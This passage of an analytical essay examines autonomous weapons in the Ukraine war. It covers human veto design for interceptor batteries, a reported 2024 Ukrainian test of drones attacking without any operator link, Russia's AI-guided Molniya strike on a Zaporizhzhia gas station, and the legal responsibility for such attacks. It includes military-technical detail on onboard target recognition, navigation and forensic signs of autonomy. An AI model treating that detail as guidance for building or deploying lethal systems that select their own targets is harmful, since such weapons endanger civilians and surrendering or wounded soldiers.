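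An interceptor battery in Ukraine could use similar rules. It might attack automatically only if an object flies at the speed and height of a Shahed, comes from an expected direction and is in a sector that Ukrainian pilots have been told to avoid. Anything else would need approval. The commander would still have to keep the rules up to date. A rule written for propeller-driven Shaheds might not cover a jet-powered one, and broadening it to include the jets might also make an F-16 a target.

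Rules made in advance do not prevent mistakes by people who depart from them or misread what they see, as happened on the Aegis ship *Vincennes*.

### What makes a veto work

Proposals for human supervision differ over how much power the supervisor should have. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, published in JURIST, the law lecturer Elliot Winter cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University. Some proposals require an ability to cancel or suspend attacks, others require "sufficient time" to intervene, and the strictest require direct control at all times. Winter thinks the strictest is the safest. But one person cannot directly control ten interceptors if ten Shaheds arrive within 20 seconds, and a defense that waits for that person will let some through.

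The supervising officer also has to be able to veto the attack on a single target. If the only control is a switch that stops the whole battery, an officer who doubts one target out of ten has to stop defending against the other nine as well, and few officers would do that on a suspicion.

The time an operator needs depends on what they have to check. Four seconds may be enough to see that a picture shows a Shahed, but not to call a neighboring unit and ask whether it has a plane in the area. An army can measure how long these checks take in exercises with realistic waves of drones, and then limit how many targets each operator supervises.

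The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but almost no independent information to use in that time. The software had classified the object as a missile, and the radio query got no answer. The experiments on automation bias found that people who have only a machine's label and their own uncertain impression often follow the machine. Interceptor pilots can also check the label against the drone's camera. If radar suggests a Shahed but the camera shows a fighter with a cockpit, the pilot has a good reason to refuse the attack. An operator who approves the attack before launch cannot make that check.

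Operators also need practice at refusing to fire. If every alarm in training is real, the fastest crew looks like the best one, and nobody learns to recognize a false alarm. Exercises should include false missile tracks and friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and should reward crews for holding fire in these cases.

Finally, operators need to be allowed to make mistakes. If an operator vetoes an attack on a doubtful target and it turns out to be a Shahed that hits an apartment building, everyone will know who let it through. If the operator allows the attack and the target is a decoy, Ukraine loses an interceptor that may cost about $3,500. Firing is usually right in such cases, but the habit of firing is dangerous when the target might have a pilot. Commanders can reduce the pressure to fire by specifying beforehand when operators should hold fire, and by defending those who follow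 that instruction even when the result is bad.

### Whether the argument extends to attacks on people

Some companies that make interceptors are already applying the same technology against ground targets. F-Drones designed the LITAVR to hit both drones and ground targets. During SkyFall's forest tests, developers pretended to be Russian soldiers, and a drone's targeting system found one of them, locked on and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off. According to the report reposted by JL, human confirmation is now required for ethical rather than technological reasons, although telling friendly soldiers from enemies remains a major challenge.

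The case for supervised defense against people is strongest when a position is under assault. For example, automatic guns might protect a few soldiers in a trench at night while enemy infantry cross a field that all civilians have left. The area is bounded, and the defenders could die if the guns fire too late. If a machine may fire without approval to protect a city, it seems unfair to deny soldiers the same protection.

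But recognizing a target as a human being leaves much more to decide than recognizing it as a Shahed. The person could be wounded, a medic, a civilian, or a soldier surrendering, like the two Russians with the cardboard sign. A gun that wrongly fires on one of these people can kill them, whereas an interceptor wasted on a decoy is usually a small loss.

People on foot are also much slower than drones. A soldier running at three meters a second needs more than a minute to cross 200 meters, so an operator often has time to look and decide, as the Droid's operator did at the crossroads. Deciding whether to fire is harder against infantry than against drones, and there is less of the time pressure that justifies supervised air defense.

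Five motorcycles approaching together at 60 kilometers an hour would cross 200 meters in 12 seconds, leaving the operator less than two and a half seconds for each. A commander could reasonably want the guns to fire without approval in that situation, but the operator would have hardly any time to notice that one of the riders had stopped and raised his hands.

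## The 2024 test of drones sent to kill without a radio link

In 2024 a Ukrainian team launched ten armed drones without giving anyone a screen or switch to supervise them, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the developer of the planned ALITA interceptor battery. He described the mission to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy's press event. The magazine published his account on June 10, 2026, as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

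The ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometers toward Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Their software searched a set area and attacked whatever it recognized there, which Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". The drones sent back no video and could not receive an order to stop. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). People then flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

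If the account is accurate, humans were fully out of the loop from launch onward.

### How good the evidence is

Almost everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence that soldiers had died this way. According to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions, and officials at a news conference said that people make the final decision. Gerald Mako thinks Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the test (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

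Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, so he has an interest in showing that the technology works. But he claimed only two soldiers and a truck, and someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more.

The published accounts also differ on the date of the test and on Kokhanovskyy's role. Mako dates the test to about mid-2024, but Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. Niles calls the drones Kokhanovskyy's own, while Tom's Hardware also describes him as a technology supplier, so it is unclear whether soldiers or company staff chose the area and launched the drones.

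The inspection afterward proves little. Many weapons were killing soldiers and destroying trucks on that part of the front, so without footage from before the attack it is hard to rule out that something else had hit the ones found. The inspection also would have missed anyone who escaped, so it does not support the claim that everything in the area would be dead.

Even at face value, the result is modest. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, three of the ten succeeded. Ten radio-controlled drones would have made about four successful strikes at the rate Jajcay recorded for his team, and one or two at the rate CSIS gives for unguided drones. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, but one test is weak evidence for that. Niles reports that Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the test, but the reason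 may just be that commanders disliked a weapon they could not call back.

The test is technically believable because the task was so crude. A drone that attacks everything in an area only has to detect a person or a vehicle, and in 2024 Avengers was already picking out vehicles by the thousand. Two assessments from 2025 seem to contradict the story. CSIS judged that autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield, but it used a demanding definition, under which a system must cope with complex and unpredictable surroundings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets, but a drone that attacks everything doesn't have to tell friend from enemy. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both sides have the capability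 but do not use it widely.

No one knows what the software detected, because there was no video link and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any recording it carries. The dead men may have been fighting, asleep or already wounded. Mako warns that missing video and operator logs make violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

A second drone could perhaps have filmed the attack from above. Piloted drones reached the area afterward, so jamming was not blocking every flight, at least by then.

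### An earlier report from Libya

The 2024 test may not have been the first of its kind. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, in which forces of the Tripoli government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

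The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not identify any attack in which the drone had chosen its own target, or anyone it had killed. Newspapers reported the episode as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, which the panel had not claimed. The head of the manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

The panel is a more independent source than Kokhanovskyy because it had no drones to sell. His claim still depends on his word, but it is the stronger of the two because he described a particular mission, gave the number of drones and the result, and said explicitly that no operator was involved.

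### What people decided before launch

The people behind the test chose the area, the approximate time, the number of drones and the kinds of object that the software would attack. Deciding where and when to attack is part of control, but nobody chose either soldier or the truck as a target. What the drones hit depended on who was there and what the software recognized.

Humans made their last decision at launch or, if pilots flew the drones part of the way, when the radio link ended. At 25 meters a second, a drone takes two minutes to fly three kilometers and three minutes 20 seconds to fly five. A person can walk 170 to 280 meters in that time, and the drone starts searching only when it arrives. A pilot who uses terminal guidance may lose contact for 20 seconds, but has already seen and marked the target.

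The people who launched the drones could know only what earlier reconnaissance had shown them. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, though the drones flew toward the Russian side. Appearances were also unreliable. A pilot from Ukraine's 23rd Mechanized Brigade said in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* that Russian soldiers had attacked in Ukrainian uniforms, and the article also reports Russian troops in civilian clothes and vehicles. Such disguises make it harder to be sure that nobody in an area is a civilian, though they may also tempt a commander to treat everyone there as hostile.

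The boundary of the area protects people only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Jamming can block satellite navigation, and a drone that then estimated its position with an error of 5 percent of the distance flown would be 250 meters off after five kilometers. Near the front, that could put it over its own side's trenches. How these drones navigated is not publicly known.

Other people can still be responsible when a weapon has no operator. According to Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), operators can be criminally liable for unlawful attacks, and commanders for ordering or approving them. Mako thinks it becomes less clear whether to hold the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state accountable. Here, though, Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that the people involved knew exactly what the drones would do. If so, the test may well satisfy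 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. It fails their tracking condition because the drones could not respond to a reason to hold fire. Prosecutors would know whom to question, though they might have no evidence of what happened.

### Minefields and artillery barrages

Armies have long used weapons that kill people nobody picked out. A soldier who lays a minefield chooses a place and a type of trigger, and a mine explodes when someone steps on it. The drones' search area worked in much the same way. Its clear advantage over a minefield was that the danger ended sooner, because a small quadcopter's battery usually runs out in well under an hour, while a mine can stay dangerous for decades.

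That difference affects how likely a passerby is to be in danger. If people wander into an area independently of one another and at a steady average rate, then

chance that someone enters = 1 − e^(−time the weapon is active ÷ average time between arrivals)

Suppose one civilian enters the attack area every two hours on average. The chance that someone enters during a ten-minute drone search is about 8 percent. For a minefield that stays active for a day, the chance is over 99.9 percent. This is why some proposals would put a time limit on each attack area.

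A time limit does not help people who are already inside the area, though, and for them the comparison with a minefield fails. Mines stay in place, so soldiers can fence off and mark a minefield, and people who see the signs can keep out. The drones flew to people who had no such warning.

The comparison with mines also fails for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who has lost a foot to a mine is fairly safe from the others if he lies still, and one who wants to surrender can stand where he is and raise his hands, but software that looks for human shapes could find them both.

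An artillery barrage is closer to the 2024 test in how long it lasts. The gunners choose an area and a time, often without seeing who is there. But an observer can watch where the shells land and tell the gunners to stop, so that only the shells already in the air will fall, whereas nobody could have stopped the other nine drones after the first one struck.

A drone may fly into a ditch because it has detected a wounded man there. He might survive an artillery barrage in the same ditch, because shells don't seek targets and may all happen to land elsewhere.

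That difference matters under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The treaty forbids targeting people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. A shell aimed at fighting soldiers may kill a wounded man beside them without anyone having targeted him, but a drone that locks on to his outline singles him out. The people who launched it could argue that they attacked an area and never meant to hit him. They would then have to explain why they used a weapon that seeks out individuals but cannot tell which ones the law protects.

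The treaty also forbids ordering that there be no survivors. "Everything will be dead" sounds close to such an order, although it is a developer's remark to a journalist and may exaggerate. Bombing soldiers is generally lawful even though a bomb also gives them no chance to surrender. But a drone crew can accept a surrender. In May 2023, on this same front, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signaled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, The Wall Street Journal reported that year. The crew dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines, whereas a drone in Terminator mode would probably have attacked him.

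The drones compare well with shelling when an area contains only enemy soldiers who are still fighting, because ten small charges that fly to people and trucks will do less damage to the surroundings than hundreds of shells. But it is difficult to know that no one else is in the area, and that this will stay true until the last drone has struck.

### Ukraine's policy in late 2026

Company representatives describe a Ukrainian ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, and Mako describes it in similar terms. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance systems, which Ukraine buys in large numbers, so the ban must concern choosing the target rather than steering the drone. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which might still allow a drone to attack an empty truck or a radar on its own. UNITED24 Media says that people must verify targets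 in the final stages of interception, and mentions no exception for unoccupied targets.

It is unclear whether these descriptions reflect a written rule. UNITED24 Media attributes the prohibition to the defense ministry's current rules, but also writes that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law and policy did not define them. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine has no regulation limiting military AI because it needs whatever kills Russians efficiently, and called this "almost an official position". The ban may be an internal instruction or a condition for buying weapons, which would reconcile these accounts. If so, the ministry could probably change it without asking parliament.

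Some people with influence over the policy want to change it. Officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, called cheap drones that search for and destroy targets "the next step", dev.ua reported. The government had also let companies train AI on combat data, partly to make drones more autonomous, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*.

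President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on July 15, 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Two weeks later, Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without any radio connection to a pilot in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). If the ministry's rules prohibit full autonomy, either they exempt tests and certain targets or someone broke them. Kokhanovskyy is therefore no longer the only person to describe Ukrainian attacks of this kind, but Fedorov's account does not confirm the 2024 test or mention any deaths.

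Fedorov's successor, Yevhen Khmara, previously commanded the Alpha special operations center of Ukraine's security service and oversaw the service's long-range operations, according to Orlova's *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry* (2026). Khmara's view of full autonomy is unclear, but the ministry has kept much the same course. Fedorov's team stayed on, according to Tetiana Nikolaenko, deputy head of the ministry's Public Anti-corruption Council, in NV's *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov’s team stays on* (2026).

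In September the ministry and Brave1 tested seven companies' drones, which can detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously, and recommended six of the systems for purchase. The source for this, OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), is an AI-generated summary and does not specify whether a person has to approve the strike. Ukrainian soldiers quoted the following month in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said the decision to attack stays with people. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI center, had also played down full autonomy as a goal in LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026).

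The soldiers and Tsvok may be sincere, but if a drone can already find and strike a target unaided, human approval is only a step in its software that an update could remove. Mako points out that armies wrote their procedures for equipment that stays the same after they buy it. A ban that depended on what drones could do would lapse as they improved, so Ukraine's policy now depends on what commanders are allowed to switch on.

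### If the enemy does not hold back

Tsvok told Gatopoulos and Arhirova that Ukraine must make decisions faster than its enemy (*Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has said that the country must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027. Russia already uses AI-guided drones, one of which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

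The argument for letting drones choose targets has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. If Russia does this, Ukraine loses soldiers by waiting for pilots, and if Russia holds back, Ukraine gains an advantage by going first. Ukraine therefore does better to delegate whatever Russia does, and Russian commanders can reason the same way. Both armies end up with weapons they cannot recall and may be no better off against each other than before. Mako adds that machines reacting to machines could escalate the fighting before anyone had time to intervene.

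Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the human in the loop a "nonsensical argument" because operators are under such pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, removing the operator would make little difference. But the West Point cadets, who could check the AI's advice against a guide, rarely followed the advice when it was wrong.

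Ukraine has already applied this reasoning to mines. It had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia had not, and in 2025 Ukraine moved to free itself from the ban so that it could use the mines too. It is hard for outsiders to tell a country under invasion that it should have accepted the disadvantage.

Even so, Russian violations of the law of armed conflict do not release Ukraine from its legal duties toward civilians or allow it to kill soldiers who are surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* stresses that people remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so the need to survive is a stronger argument for using one lawfully than for attacking people the law protects.

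The argument also assumes that delegating gives an advantage. The Red Cross warns that AI is especially prone to fail when an opponent tries to deceive it, and Russia has good reason to try. Tsvok told LB.ua that AI is Ukraine's "asymmetric" answer to a larger enemy, but it stays asymmetric only while Russia lacks comparable software. Once both sides have it, the advantage may go to whichever can build more drones.

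A writer in ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) expects autonomous weapons to do the most harm to people who can neither make them nor defend themselves against them. Ukraine can make these weapons, but techniques it proves in combat could spread to armies fighting people who can't make them.

Ukraine can also meet much of the need with terminal guidance and fiber-optic drones. Neither helps when the target is beyond the reach of any cable and the radio link fails before a pilot can find it. A commander who has to destroy an air defense radar deep in Crimea may have no good alternative to a drone that finds the radar without a pilot. That drone could be programmed to attack only that type of radar, and the commander would still have to consider the crew and anyone living nearby. But the need to destroy a radar does not justify sending a drone to attack every person it finds.

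## The strike on a Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026

On the afternoon of July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It killed three people, whom The Insider names as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that nobody had been flying the drone.

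Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said people had programmed the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, to fly to that gas station, and that its software would then pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (Tom's Hardware).

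The regional governor gave a slightly different account on the day. According to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, he counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and said the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars. His death toll was probably lower because it was early. The difference in location matters more, because a drone that reached the grounds may have been diving at a target its software had picked, while one that hit a building on the way in may not have picked a target yet. The later account is more likely to be right, since it is more detailed and comes from people who had time to investigate.

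### Russian tests before the strike

Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya from foam and plywood, and the Russian state financed mass production after the drone proved useful at the front, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The first version reportedly cost about $300. The mass-produced models already had simple terminal guidance, which follows moving, high-contrast objects without identifying them.

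Russia had tried out target-selection software on a more advanced drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025, but no modem or other means of communication in those it intercepted in October and November. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, thinks Russia has applied what it learned from the V2U to the Molniya. He said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that the new Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, the same image-recognition program that the V2U reportedly uses. YOLOv5 is freely available and draws a box around each object it finds, then gives the box a label and a confidence score. The small computer that runs it costs a few hundred dollars. That could double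 the price of a $300 drone, but the drone would still be far cheaper than the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs around $50,000.

Beskrestnov said in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that V2Us attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia the same month. On July 3, three days before the deaths at the gas station, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia "en masse", Levytska reports in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). A few days after the strike, Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of one. Its preliminary assessment was that Russia's 50th Varyag brigade was the main operator, alongside Rubicon, the unit that hunts Ukrainian drone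 crews, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

Bondar told The New York Times that the gas station attack would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. But her own report from April mentions earlier civilian casualties from the V2U. It also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. The casualties may have been injuries rather than deaths, and an operator may have ordered the May attack, since Ukraine was still finding modems in V2Us that summer. The Zaporizhzhia strike may be the first such killing with good evidence, though earlier ones are possible.

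### How to tell that a weapon acted alone

To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators must establish that nobody could steer it during the flight and that nobody had fixed the exact aim point before launch. For decades, cruise missiles have flown unaided to coordinates that a person entered, and a drone that does the same has not chosen its target.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
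|---|---|---|
| No antennas | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A pilot could have used a fiber-optic cable |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | The drones sent no video to a pilot by radio | A cable, or a drone that receives orders but sends nothing |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyze its own camera images | The computer might only have handled navigation |
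| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellites | Someone might still have fixed the aim point |
| Readable code listing types of target | The software could choose an object to attack | That function may not have been active on this flight |

Each finding has another possible explanation, but few explanations fit all of them. A fiber-optic cable would explain the missing antennas and the radio silence, and Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a Molniya controlled this way. But a cable would also leave a spool in the wreckage and kilometers of glass fiber along the route, and a pilot steering by cable would have little need for stored terrain images. The code is the most important finding because it is the only one that directly concerns the choice of a target. Investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer's storage.

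The best evidence would be a record of the fatal flight. If the drone's computer saved its camera images, along with what the software detected and how it steered, investigators could see whether the software had found a propane tank before the drone hit the wall. Without such a record, they could run the recovered software on pictures of the gas station and see which objects it picked out. That test would show only what the drone was likely to do. The published accounts describe neither a flight record nor such a test.

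Ukrainian officials supplied nearly all the evidence. They showed reporters the wrecks of two drones that had failed to explode, and the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. The finding embarrassed Nvidia, so the company had no reason to help the Ukrainian case. But Nvidia confirmed only the type of computer, and similar modules have turned up in several other Russian weapons.

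Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones, while The Insider writes that the computers came from other drones. Both could be right if "this attack" means any of the half dozen drones in the group. In that case, the claim that the fatal drone was autonomous would rest partly on its resemblance to the others.

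Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless and in persuading other countries to cut off Russia's supply of chips. But Beskrestnov had described Molniyas without antennas before anyone died at the gas station, so nobody invented that account to explain these deaths. When he first reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, he said that its navigation, search for targets and attack could become fully autonomous in the near future. The same equipment can therefore run software with different degrees of autonomy, and an inspector who finds no antenna still has to read the code to determine how autonomous the drone was.

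Future investigators may not be able to read the data stored on a recovered drone. Beskrestnov told Euromaidan Press that the drone Ukraine shot down in July contained a circuit meant to destroy it when someone opened the cover. Russia could also encrypt the storage.

Footage of a drone's flight is much weaker evidence than its code of whether a person or software was steering. The Lancet's maker says it hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and some descriptions of the upgraded Lancet suggest that AI steers the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the maneuvers looked more like those of a human pilot. A viewer could also mistake a software fault for a person's change of mind. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage of a Lancet that locked on to an armored vehicle and then veered away at the last minute, and cites it as an example of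 faulty software.

### What people chose and what the software chose

If the Ukrainian account is right, people made their last decision when they programmed and launched the drone. They could not stop it after that, because it had no antenna to receive an order. A Molniya covering 30 kilometers at 25 meters a second would fly for 20 minutes, 60 times as long as the unsupervised part of the guided FPV attack described earlier. Most of the customers at the pumps when the drone took off would have left by the time it arrived, and others would have taken their place. The operators could be almost certain that people would be at the gas station, but they could not have known who.

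In Zaporizhzhia a person had chosen the gas station, and the software only had to choose an object there. It had much less to decide than in the 2024 Ukrainian test, where it searched an area for people and vehicles. In Beskrestnov's example of how such a drone can work, an operator sends it in a certain direction, shows it what a warehouse looks like and tells it to attack the first one it sees. The drone then chooses the building itself, and the operator might not know whose it is.

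A gas station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action, for instance by supplying army vehicles, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. No published account gives evidence that this station met these conditions. Air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, and at military recruitment centers, but that its reasons were unclear.

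Attacks on gas stations elsewhere in Ukraine look like a policy. The governor of the Sumy region counted 13 in June 2026 and said Russia was trying to disrupt logistics and the supply of fuel to communities, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). Disrupting army logistics can be a lawful aim, but depriving civilians of fuel is not. Even a strike on a gas station that supplied the army would raise the question of proportionality if drivers were filling their cars next to the propane.

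In this attack, people decided to strike a gas station, and the software was to decide where on the site to hit. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defenses, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike", which overstates the software's role here. The gravest wrong was probably sending explosives to a place where civilians were buying fuel, and that would have been just as wrong with a pilot at the controls.

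The software's choice of target may not have contributed to these deaths, since the drone hit the wall before it reached any propane tank. A drone without AI could have hit the same wall while flying to fixed coordinates. It is not known why this one failed to avoid the building. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said its makers had trained it in virtual reality, and software that performs well in a simulated city may do worse in a real one. But he was talking about how the drone tracks objects, not how it avoids walls.

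The lack of a pilot may still have mattered. A pilot watching live video might have seen the building in time to climb, or seen people below and turned away. But pilots lose the video feed when a drone descends behind buildings, so a pilot might not have saved anyone. If the drone had cleared the wall and worked as its makers intended, it would have exploded against a propane tank, which could have killed more people.

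### Whether anyone is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to fight with weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers for choices they could not predict, or the commander for choices that orders did not control, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. This is the best-known version of the responsibility gap.

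Sparrow was thinking of machines far more capable than the Molniya. His example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The Molniya flew toward the gas station because someone had sent it there, so the commander cannot claim that the machine departed from the plan by attacking civilian property. A gap in responsibility could still arise if the law required a kind of carelessness or intent that nobody involved had.

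**The commander.** Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. A commander could have checked what the gas station was used for, attacked at night or used a drone that someone could call back. If this was a test, holding it over an inhabited city is hard to excuse, because a few empty buildings on a firing range would have been enough to test whether the drone could fly around them. These failures happened before or at launch, so the software's later actions don't excuse them.

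To convict someone, the International Criminal Court must generally find that they acted with intent and knowledge, under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness is not enough, and the court's judges have generally held that knowingly taking a risk is not enough either.

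Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks this leaves the three deaths without a culprit. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim", he writes. But the Rome Statute also makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander meant to attack the gas station and knew the facts that made it civilian, but not that the commander had a particular victim in mind or that the drone was supposed to hit a specific tank. In 2024 the court included this crime among the charges when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

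Proving that the commander intended the deaths would be harder, since many drones never arrive. Suppose each drone had a one in three chance of getting through. A commander who sent only one would know that deaths at the gas station were possible, but not that they would happen. If the commander sent six, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one got through would be 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91 percent. A commander who sends drones in waves will therefore find it difficult to claim that nobody expected one to arrive.

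Article 57 applies to the people who plan and order attacks, so it does not cover a programmer who only trained the software. The list of target classes could still incriminate the programmer. Someone who teaches software to recognize tanks or radars can reasonably expect the army to use it on military targets, but that is much harder to believe about propane tanks. A programmer who added that class knowing that the army would send the drones to ordinary gas stations could be an accomplice. A prosecutor would generally have to show that the programmer wanted to help commit the crime or knowingly contributed to a group's plan to commit it.

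Many other people may have contributed code or parts without knowing about any attack. The creators of YOLOv5 made a general tool, and Nvidia says it sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia. The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Russian freelancers had used its Claude model while working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The published evidence does not connect that work to the Zaporizhzhia strike. If the drone hit the wall because of a programming error, whoever made the error was at most negligent, and negligence does not meet the requirement of Article 30.

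Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended. Russia would therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack on the gas station even if investigators never learned who had programmed the drone. Getting Russia to pay would be difficult, as it would be for an attack with ordinary missiles.

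The law professor Michael Schmitt made the general case for this view in 2013, in a reply to critics of autonomous weapons. He argued that a human is still responsible for an attack that no human controls, because someone has to program the weapon and someone has to decide to use it. Whoever deploys it remains responsible, including for judging beforehand whether it can be used with the necessary precautions. His argument fits this case well because the people who launched the drone knew what it was for and where it was going.

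Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that nobody can verify what a drone detected while flying behind enemy lines without a communications link. That makes guilt harder to prove, but a person can be responsible even when a court cannot prove it. In Zaporizhzhia, outside observers could also see the most important human choice, which was to send drones to gas stations, because the drones kept coming there.

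His other objection is stronger. He expects a commander will rarely face prosecution if a system kills in a way that nobody foresaw. Suppose the same drone had been heading for a military recruitment center, which can be a lawful target, when it hit the same wall and killed the same three people. The commander would have intended a lawful attack, and the programmer would have made a mistake. Unless the commander knew that the drone was almost certain to crash into homes, neither would meet the requirement of Article 30, and no one would be guilty of a war crime for the deaths.

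That gap already exists for missiles that go astray. Autonomous weapons could widen it if they fail more often, or in ways that are harder to trace to a person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes closing it with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Some treaty proposals would also limit which classes of target software may attack. Another remedy would be to criminalize reckless deployment, so that a commander who skipped the tests could not plead ignorance.

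### Whether a drone that looks could spare civilians

Some experts draw the opposite lesson from such weapons and argue, Kramer reports, that future weapons should be required to have AI. Their reason is that an ordinary bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit, whereas a drone with a camera can make a decision before it strikes. The argument has some force, because a shell fired at an empty road will still land there if a school bus drives up, while a drone could in principle recognize the bus and turn away.

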